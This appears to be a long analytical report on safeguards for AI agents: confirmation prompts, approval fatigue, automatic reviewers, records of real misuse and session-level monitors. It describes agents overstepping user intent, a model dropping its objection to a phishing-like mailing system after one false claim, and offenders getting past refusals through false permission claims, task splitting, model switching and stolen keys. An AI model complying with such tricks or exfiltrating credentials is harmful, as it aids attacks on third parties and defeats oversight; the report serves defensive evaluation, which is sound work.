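A developer worried about misuse has to consider harm to people other than the user. A user loses nothing by posting a restaurant review and can easily delete it, so an agent that asks for confirmation only when the user could lose something would post the review without asking, even if it could harm the restaurant.

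OpenAI has published how often its agents ask when they should:

| Agent or model | Date | Risky actions in general | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | not given | not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The tests may differ between rows, and OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate, so the small changes mean little. The measure also ignores unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

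The measure also leaves out what users do when the agent asks. OpenAI wrote that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. That figure is close to the share of risky actions for which the agent asked for confirmation, so the estimate seems to depend on users catching nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm.

OpenAI lets businesses that build on GPT-5.6 write their own confirmation policy, alongside OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions. A business could, for example, require approval before the agent posts a public review or messages a stranger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra makes fewer unauthorized transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes automated monitoring of all customers' tool use with Astra, but this monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model.

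### What the person sees

In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator selects all the emails under a label, shows a screenshot and asks whether to delete them. The question doesn't include the number of emails, so a user who expects to lose 30 might approve the deletion of 3,000. Tenten, a site for developers, recommends showing the target, scope and expected change. For a payment, this would mean the recipient's name, the amount and the account it comes from.

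The harness should take the details it shows the user from the tool call itself. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked or mistaken agent can describe the action wrongly. Showing where each detail came from would also help. A user is more likely to question a bank account number if the screen shows that the agent copied it from an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracing data to its source could make human checks more effective.

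Some users can't judge an action even when the screen describes it clearly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks developers to approve commands that most of them can read. Anthropic's Cowork agent is for office workers, and *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company didn't want to rely on them to judge such commands. Cowork instead runs the code in an isolated virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

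### One approval or many

An approval can cover one action or every similar action from then on. Broad approvals save time but can remove the safeguard. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these permissions let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

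When the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, blocks an action, the user can approve that action for one retry, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewer still checks the retry. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar limit for data, in which a user grants an agent one-time access to sensitive information.

Narrow approvals protect honest users from agreeing to more than they intended. They do less to prevent misuse, because a dishonest user can approve each action in turn, or approve a whole class of actions in advance if the product allows it.

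### When nobody answers

If the user is away when the agent asks for confirmation, the agent can wait, stop or carry on. Watch mode makes it wait. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that the agent can sometimes continue when it asks for feedback and gets none. This is reasonable for choosing between two hotel search pages, but not for making the booking. The agent should treat silence as a refusal when an action is hard to reverse.

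Some agents run as background jobs with nobody there to ask. Claude Code ends such a job if its automatic checker blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in total. OpenAI distinguishes a refusal from a check that timed out, and tells Codex that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a harmless action because of a slow connection.

### Approval fatigue

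People who have to approve many harmless actions stop reading the requests. Anthropic noticed this within weeks of launching Claude Code. In May 2026, it reported that users approved about 93% of permission requests, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Rejections are better evidence of whether people pay attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

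Anthropic also ran a controlled trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose customer database was at risk. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

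Attention fades because careful reading takes time and harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve 100 actions a day, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a request takes 20 seconds to read properly or three seconds to click through. Careful reading would take 33 minutes a day and clicking through would take five. A harmful request would arrive about once every 100 working days, so the developer would spend about 56 hours reading for each one, which few people would keep up.

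To estimate the chance that the developer notices the harmful request, assume that all 100 requests come in one session and that the harmful one is equally likely to be any of them. Assume also that the trial's early rate applies to the first 50 requests and its later rate to the rest:

$$0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

The developer would miss it about nine times out of ten.

One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that lets it work freely inside the project folder but blocks network access by default, and this cut permission requests by 84%. The same cut would leave 16 of the 100 daily requests in the example. Reading those 16 carefully would take just over five minutes, about as long as clicking through all 100.

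However, even fresh testers in the trial missed five out of six dangerous commands. At that rate, a person would have only a 17% chance of noticing a harmful request among the 16, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Showing better information on the screen or asking about a whole plan instead of each command might help, but the trial tested neither.

Experienced users of Claude Code let actions run without confirmation about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting depends on the user noticing that something has gone wrong, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in teams.

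### Letting software approve

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model approve many of the actions that users previously approved themselves. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the company announced in October that it would extend this to most of its apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Like some request classifiers, this one is a cascade, with a quick yes or no first and longer reasoning only about flagged actions. Anthropic published these error rates:

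| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the actual rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a general request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the project's history, and it sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

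In the trial with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed. Requiring both checks would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more, but would have interrupted people 1,053 times.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode does much worse on ambiguous ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in running computer systems. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

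Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may prefer manual approval, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user. On artificial tests, the reviewer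 caught 90.3% of cases where the agent overreached.

A reviewer adds less when the agent already behaves well. Tenten reports that in OpenAI's internal test of computer use, auto-review cut the rate of unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures protection against a malicious user. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly requested them, and Anthropic's comparison of real sessions excludes harm that the user requested. Both systems try to work out what the user wants, so a user who makes a harmful aim plain may get approval more easily than one who is vague.

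### The deceived employee

An honest user can also give a harmful instruction. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The request and the prompt both looked routine, but one of the prompt's steps was to send the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 more times, and Claude sent the details in 24 of those runs.

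All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such tricks work in general. It does show that an agent can conclude little from the fact that an instruction came from its user. The employee entered the instruction but hadn't written it and didn't understand what it would do. Anthropic says its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, so they had nothing unusual to detect. If the employee had been a thief, the agent would have received the same words, and the defences would have had nothing more to detect.

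A confirmation step could have helped the deceived employee by stating plainly that the agent was about to send login details outside the company, but it would not have stopped a thief. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked in this case, by keeping the login details out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing message whatever the user wanted.

Anthropic has since added a similar rule to auto mode. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Users can still switch to another mode or run the command themselves, so the rule is better at protecting users who have been tricked than at stopping those who intend to send the data. To stop dishonest staff, an employer also has to remove those alternatives.

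### Approval from somebody other than the user

Confirmation can prevent deliberate misuse if the person confirming the action doesn't share the user's aim. At work, this could be a manager or a second employee. Companies have long required two signatures on large payments for the same reason.

Some of the necessary controls exist. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* describes settings that let an organisation decide when a person must confirm a consequential action. In Codex, the organisation's review policy takes precedence over the user's own, and the reviewer can stop a user from overriding certain kinds of denial. But requiring a person's approval does little to prevent misuse if that person is the employee who gave the instruction. The request has to go to someone else who can see both the instruction and the action.

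A second person asked to confirm an agent's actions also gets tired of checking them. In an invented example, a company's agent makes 400 payments a month, ten of them above £5,000, and each takes three minutes to check properly. Checking every payment would take 20 hours a month, while checking only the ten large ones would take half an hour. But that would leave 390 payments unchecked, so an employee could avoid review by splitting a theft into smaller amounts. A limit on the total sent to any one recipient would make this harder.

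A second approver also has to be independent. An employee of a small firm may not dare to refuse the owner, and someone using an agent at home usually has no one else to ask.

For home users, the business the agent deals with can do the check. A bank knows whether a customer has paid an account before, and a pharmacy can look up a prescription. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that merchants and host sites may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. A shop has to recognise agents before it can apply special rules to them. ChatGPT agent makes this possible by signing each web request it sends, according to the AI Agent Index. But an agent that taps through an ordinary phone app may look just like the phone's owner.

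Outside checks work best when they rely on something the user can't make up. In the phone study, a false diagnosis was enough to get an agent a prescription. A record from a doctor who had examined the patient would have been harder to fake. Similarly, a bank can stop a thief who is using a stolen phone by calling the account holder on a different phone. But if the account holder is the one paying for something illegal, the bank is only asking the same user to approve the payment again.

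The last option is to delay the action. A bank might hold an unusually large payment for a day, or a company might keep deleted files for a month before erasing them. The delay gives a second approver time to read the request properly, or a victim time to complain. It also lets someone see related actions together. If a review site holds new reviews for a day, a moderator might see two hundred about the same product before any of them appears.

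A delay is useless if nobody reviews the action during it, because a threatening message is still harmful if it is sent a day later. Delays also inconvenience honest people, some of whom need to pay or publish urgently. They are easiest to justify for large or irreversible actions that are rarely urgent, such as a first payment to a new recipient or the permanent deletion of a company's records.

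## Comparing the safeguards with records of real misuse

The laboratory tests described so far mostly give an agent a fixed task and record what it does. A real offender can argue with a refusal, try again the next day or take the request to another model. Records of real misuse capture some of these attempts. They come mainly from offenders' computers, where coding agents leave logs of what the user typed, and from providers, who can see what passes through their services.

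### Logs from offenders' computers

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs it had recovered from people who used coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some users were writing malicious software, and some were running frauds or other criminal operations. Others were looking for security flaws, and Talos often couldn't tell whether they were criminals or legitimate researchers.

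Talos concluded that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most users simply said that they owned the target system or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, and in many cases the model went ahead without asking for evidence. Some stored a general statement of permission where the agent would read it in every session. Others spread the work over several sessions and files. Hephaestus, a toolkit that carried out intrusions unattended, mostly in Southeast Asia, divided each operation among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

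Some users switched models after a refusal. A Spanish-speaking operator attacking small apps inside the messaging service Telegram spent a long time trying to persuade one model, then switched to one without safeguards. The work went quickly after that, and in at least one case the agent copied a database with over 1,300 users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that offenders may use different models at different points in an operation. A provider can therefore record a successful refusal while the attack continues on another company's model.

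The individual cases are more mixed than Talos's summary suggests. In one of 64 sessions left by a Portuguese-speaking security tester, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. In another, it declined to make a form for stealing login details. But elsewhere in the same logs, the agent started attacking a site's login page after only a short claim that the user owned the site. It tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site, without success. Models also frequently demanded proof of authorisation from apparent novices who wanted help with bug bounties. Talos doesn't publish the number of logs or the share of harmful requests that models refused, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from its findings, but they are good evidence that the models applied their rules inconsistently.

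One bug hunter gave the agent a detailed list of the systems it was allowed to test, apparently from a real contract. A Russian-speaking fraudster gave the agent a written assurance that every target was approved. The agent receives both as text from the user, so asking for proof helps only if the agent can check the answer with someone else, such as the company that runs the bounty programme.

Stricter refusals would also hinder the people trying to stop these attacks. In the Talos newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a member of the group argues that a refusal during an investigation can slow or halt it and give the attacker more time. The writer wants security teams to set their own limits on their agents. That would suit an honest team, but the provider would first have to verify its customers.

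### The attack tool that came before the objection

One user in the Talos logs wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The user claimed to be testing the protection on a home network. The model asked about the target, accepted the answers and wrote the software.

The user then complained that "bots" were not connecting properly. The bots turned out to be Android televisions, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model began to object at this point, and it kept objecting while the user insisted that the devices were the user's own virtual machines and that the traffic was only a simulation.

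These late objections had some value. The user understood little about programming and relied on the model to fix faults, so every repair meant another argument. But the basic tool already existed, and later refusals couldn't undo that. Talos treats attacks with the tool as a possible next step for the user and doesn't report any.

A laboratory test could easily score this conversation as a success for the safeguard, because the agent ended by refusing. The phone study, for example, identified refusals from the agent's closing message. A tester who wants to measure protection should save what the agent has produced by the time it first objects, and check whether that output works. Two agents with the same refusal rate could differ greatly on this measure if one stops before writing any code and the other stops after delivering most of it.

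The case also suggests that the check could come earlier. Ownership of the target mattered from the beginning, and the model had only the user's word for it. A deployer that runs load tests for its customers could require them to prove that they control a server before any traffic goes to it. This works only if the deployer runs the test itself, because a customer who gets the code from the agent can remove the check.

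### The objection that one claim reversed

Another user built a bulk-mail system with an AI agent over five sessions. The system could handle tens of millions of records. It sent real messages to old addresses and recorded which addresses still accepted mail, because those would be more valuable in later campaigns. The messages looked like account notices from Tubely, a social site that was active around 2010.

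When the user asked about the law, the model sensibly distinguished between a company cleaning up its own mailing list and a company writing to strangers. It pointed out that the people in one dataset, customers of an online grocer, had never signed up for Tubely, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent".

The user replied that Tubely had once had about 50 million people, and presented the addresses as belonging to them. The model withdrew its objection and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". Without any prompting from the user, it also explained away dataset names that pointed to other companies as labels that somebody inside the business must have chosen.

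The model had good reasons to doubt the claim. Besides the names, the user had elsewhere described the datasets as separate groups of people, including shoppers and gamers. Talos also found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely took new members' address books and sent invitations to everyone in them. So even if the addresses had come from Tubely, their owners might never have joined.

A test that ended with the model's first answer would have recorded a correct objection and missed the reversal. To catch the reversal, a tester has to reply with a false claim and see what the model does next. The tester should also include cases where the claim is true. For the mailing system, the tester could write two versions of the same conversation, one with sign-up records that support the user's claim and one with records that contradict it. The model should drop its objection only in the first version,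 and only after checking the records.

An outside platform, Gmail, did begin to limit this user's mail because the messages lacked a valid digital signature from the sender's domain. But this was a technical fault that the agent had failed to fix, and a more competent sender would have avoided the limits.

### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

A provider's records cover many more users than a collection of recovered logs. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers chose these 832 from a larger number because their records were detailed enough to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

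Each account's risk score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The parts are added rather than multiplied so that a zero in one does not cancel the others. Working malware with no known victim can therefore score highly, and the score measures how concerned a defender should be, not how much damage occurred.

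Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring method, because moving through a network usually means there is already a victim.

Two signs that investigators often rely on were weak indicators of risk. The user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. In a straight-line relationship, skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7% (the squares of the correlations). The account with the highest possible score used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Use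 of a coding agent didn't help identify risky accounts either, since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code and their risk was about the same as that of the others.

A laboratory test made up of requests to write malicious code covers what most of these users did, but it omits the activity most closely associated with high risk, which is an agent working inside a live network. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers and probes to detect such activity.

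The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A rough calculation shows how much better it would have to be to explain the whole rise. In the first period there were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for each low-risk one, and in the second about 1.28:

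$$\frac{0.561/0.439}{0.335/0.665} \approx 2.5$$

The rise suggests, but doesn't establish, that users became more dangerous. The figures would look the same if offenders hadn't changed but Anthropic had become two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. The requirement that an account have enough detail could have a similar effect if investigators began keeping fuller records of serious cases. Neither explanation seems impossible, since Anthropic was building new detection systems that year.

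### Intrusions that lasted for weeks

False claims of permission have worked against Anthropic's models for some time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who claimed to be an authorised security tester and used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity.

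The next month, Anthropic detected a larger operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Its software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The report doesn't say when the operation began, so the delay before detection is unknown.

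Google observed the same weakness in Gemini. A user asked for help with a system that somebody had broken into, and Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be taking part in a security competition, got the help, and kept using this story for several weeks. An offender can therefore use one successful lie to get many answers.

In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, some offenders also disguised their requests as other customers'. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks that spring ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a company's software access to a model. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the rightful owners' own.

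The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Claude also helped to build a website where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Much of that work would have looked like ordinary programming, since a search engine for stolen records works much like one for a library. A classifier that judged only the code could easily miss the harm.

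Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and kept notes so that work could continue between sessions. One part of the programme found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Legitimate security companies do similar research, and one of the students was applying for a job at such a company. The group's attacks on real organisations made its purpose much clearer than the research alone could have.

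Anthropic banned the accounts behind this group, but doesn't report what first drew its attention to either operation. That information would help other defenders judge how well the safeguards worked, since the same ban could follow a classifier alert on the first day or an outside tip a month later.

The delay matters because AI-assisted intrusions can be fast. In a different case in the same report, criminals went from one stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Detection that takes a week can protect later victims, but it would come too late for this company. Tests of monitoring should therefore report whether anyone intervened and how much the offender had done by then.

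### The people missing from the records

Recovered logs are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail, because nobody recovers many logs from people who gave up. Suppose that 1,000 people ask an agent for attack software. It refuses 700 of them, who lose interest, and the other 300 talk it into helping. Investigators later recover logs from 30 computers, all of them belonging to people who went on to attack somebody. Every log contains a safeguard that failed, although the safeguard stopped 70% of the people who tried. (These numbers are invented.)

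Talos could study these users because they had made mistakes, so its collection is also less likely to include careful offenders who delete logs or protect their servers properly. Anthropic's records similarly cover only the accounts it caught. If the most skilled users are the hardest to catch, the banned accounts will make offenders look less skilled than they are.

These biases make refusals look weaker than they are, because the records omit people who gave up, and make monitoring look stronger than it is, because the records omit people whom nobody noticed. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

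Online forums for cybercriminals give a different view, because people also go there to complain about what didn't work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from such forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read a sample of more than 3,000. They later added material up to July 2026. Forum users had early successes getting around the safeguards of mainstream models, but became frustrated after late 2024. Working methods became hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Many users turned to models they could run themselves, but these were generally slower and much less useful.

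Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough effort and expense to limit large-scale misuse by beginners, even when a determined person can get around them. They also found that beginners gained little from AI coding tools, while people who could already program saved time. Talos likewise found that a user's skill largely determined the result. These findings are compatible with the weak correlation between skill and risk in Anthropic's data because the two measure different things. An expert can build a better tool than a novice even if the model contributes as much to the novice's work.

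The forum evidence leaves out private groups, and people with a profitable method have good reason not to publish it. The researchers argue that widespread success would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, which they did not find. This argument is reasonable for open forums but weaker for professional criminals or governments. A user who got help by claiming to own a server also might not think of this as getting around a safeguard, or bother to post about it.

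A provider could reduce the problem by having people review a random sample of sessions that no safeguard had flagged. If reviewers found no serious misuse in 10,000 sessions, the provider could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.03%, assuming the reviewers could recognise misuse. In ten million sessions, that would still allow for up to about 3,000 with serious misuse. The review would also expose the conversations of thousands of innocent users, which is a serious drawback when the result might be reassuring but couldn't rule out rare harm.

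### What the records say about stronger safeguards

In its September report, Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse." They help show what offenders can do, but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

The cyber cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. None involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, the models with Anthropic's strongest cyber safeguards. Those safeguards could explain the difference, but there are other possible reasons. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. Because of its June launch and suspension, Fable was available to the public for only a little over two of those nine months, and Mythos was never generally available. Some offenders may have preferred cheaper models or kept using software they had already built around an older one. Others may have misused Fable without being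 noticed. And since Fable passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an Opus model, some misuse that began on Fable could appear in the records as use of Opus.

A distillation attempt provides more direct evidence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills. Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and the researchers eventually switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

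Here the stronger safeguards changed the behaviour of determined, well-funded people. But one of the models they chose instead was also Anthropic's, so the company had protected its best model while still selling a usable alternative. How much the safeguards protect anyone depends on how much worse that alternative is.

To find out how often a refusal merely moves an offender to another model, a provider would have to track the users it refuses. Anthropic could count how many accounts tried a certain kind of attack on Fable, how many stopped after a refusal, and how many tried the same attack on an older Claude model within the next few days. It couldn't track users who left for a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model unless the other company shared its records or, as in the Talos cases, the user left the logs behind.

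## Watching the whole sequence of actions in a session

The espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 divided its attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A safeguard that checks one message or tool call at a time can approve every step of such an attack, so a monitor has to check the whole sequence of actions.

### Four permitted steps

Suppose a school gives its staff an agent for office work. Teachers must not know whose exam papers they are marking, so each paper carries a code instead of a name. A teacher asks the agent to do four things, one after another:

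1. Save the seating plan, which shows who sat at each desk, as file A.
2. Save the collection record, which shows which paper came from each desk, as file B.
3. Join A and B wherever the desks match, and save the result as file C.
4. Email file C to the teacher.

The school office regularly does each of these things for good reasons, but together they break the rule by revealing to the teacher who wrote each paper.

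A check on the fourth step alone can use only a file name and a staff member's address. A more capable model would do no better with the same information, because the evidence is in the earlier steps.

To catch this, a monitor needs the history, which shows what file C contains, and the proposed action, which shows that the file is about to reach a marker while there is still time to stop it. It also needs the rule, to know why that matters, and the stated goal, which can change the verdict. The table would be harmless if marking had finished and the teacher wanted it for a parents' evening. The teacher might invent that explanation, so the monitor should check it against the marking records.

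*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, a model trained to check an agent's behaviour. The guard reads the request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed action, but not the deployer's own rules. It learns general categories of risk in training, so the school would have to supply its exam rule some other way.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how well single steps reveal a bad trajectory. In its test cases, every step used a legitimate tool, but the trajectory as a whole departed from the user's task. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. The best of nine single-step measures reached 73%. A language model that judged whether the trajectory had kept to its role, goal and evidence reached 97% to 99%. Part of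 that gap may come from asking better questions rather than from reading the whole trajectory. These cases also involve agents that drift from their task or that outsiders redirect. In misuse, the user's request is itself harmful, so a harmful trajectory can match it perfectly.

### Three designs and their costs

An action check reads each proposed action on its own before it runs. A cumulative monitor re-reads everything in the session so far before each action. A final review reads the whole session once, after it ends.

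If a task has $N$ steps of $\ell$ tokens each, the action check and the final review both read $N\ell$ tokens. The cumulative monitor reads

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + N\ell = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,\ell$$

*AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes a benchmark of 1,000 long trajectories that average 49 tool calls and 57,500 tokens. If all steps were the same length, re-reading the history before every call would take about 1.44 million tokens, 25 times as many as reading it once.

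| Design | Tokens read in a 49-call task | Delay | Chance to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action check | 57,500 | A short pause before each call | Good if the action looks harmful alone, poor otherwise |
| Cumulative monitor | 1.44 million | A pause that grows with the session | Good, if it recognises the pattern before the last step |
| Final review | 57,500 | None during the task | None in this session |

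The monitor can avoid some of the work of re-reading the context by saving its intermediate results from the previous step. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests a monitor without this cache and therefore treats the measured overhead as an upper limit.

A design can be too slow to use even when its cost is acceptable. *ToolSafe* (2026) argues that guards which reason at length are too slow to check every tool call. Small specialised models can reduce the delay. The AgentDoG2 models have 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and one of them judges trajectories almost 100 times as fast as the previous version, with comparable performance.

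Reviewing a session after it ends can still protect later users. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each finished session and write rules based on the harmful ones. The agent then received these rules with similar requests. On AgentHarm, this cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's harm score from 42.6% to 6.2%, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, cut the harm score further, to 3.0%, but lowered the harmless-task score to 57.5%. The agent started with no rules, so it had none to stop the first harmful task of a new kind.

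### Misuse over several turns

Most agent tests send a harmful task as a single request. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) instead used a simulated user who pursued the goal through a conversation and adapted to the agent's answers. The tests covered 44 AgentHarm scenarios, each in four wordings, and allowed up to ten attempts of up to ten turns. The scores are for the English conversations and measure how much of the harmful work each agent carried out.

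| Model | Single request | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

The right-hand column gives the best result from all the attempts, so some of the increase probably comes from retrying rather than from spreading the task out. But cutting the limit to five attempts lowered the scores only slightly.

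The researchers also ran three of the models in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Earlier work on chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data, but these agents showed no consistent pattern. A user who can choose the language still has an advantage. Against GPT-5.1, the simulated user completed its plan in 44% to 53% of cases in any single language, but in 77% of cases it succeeded in at least one of the seven languages tested.

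Talokar and colleagues then tried three simple safeguards on Qwen3-Next. The table gives the average relative reduction in the agent's scores over all seven languages.

| Safeguard | Reduction in harmful work | Reduction in harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 37.3% | 5.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 did best in English, where it reduced harmful work by 3.8% and wrongly flagged two harmless prompts. It screens for prompt injection and attempts to override a model's rules, which ordinary-looking requests don't contain. The moderation service checked both the user's messages and the agent's replies, but its effect ranged from 17.2% in French to 2.4% in Telugu.

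The safety prompt told the agent to refuse if the conversation as a whole revealed a harmful plan. The agent could already see the whole conversation, which may be why the prompt worked better than filtering. But it was far from sufficient. In English, Qwen3-Next still did about 41% of the harmful work, down from 68% under the same five-attempt limit. The prompt reduced harmful work by 41% to 47% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only by 14% to 26% for GPT-5.1.

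The researchers left Llama Guard out of the main comparison because it rejected 47.2% of harmless prompts in a preliminary test. They measured false refusals only on single requests, so the low figures for the other safeguards may not hold for long, harmless conversations, where a filter has more chances to make a mistake.

### Cheap monitors that read the conversation

Monitors designed to read the accumulated conversation do better. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested several such monitors on tasks split into three to thirteen requests. A language model wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated the tools. These results come from monitors that ran on Gemma 4 26B and wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

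| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

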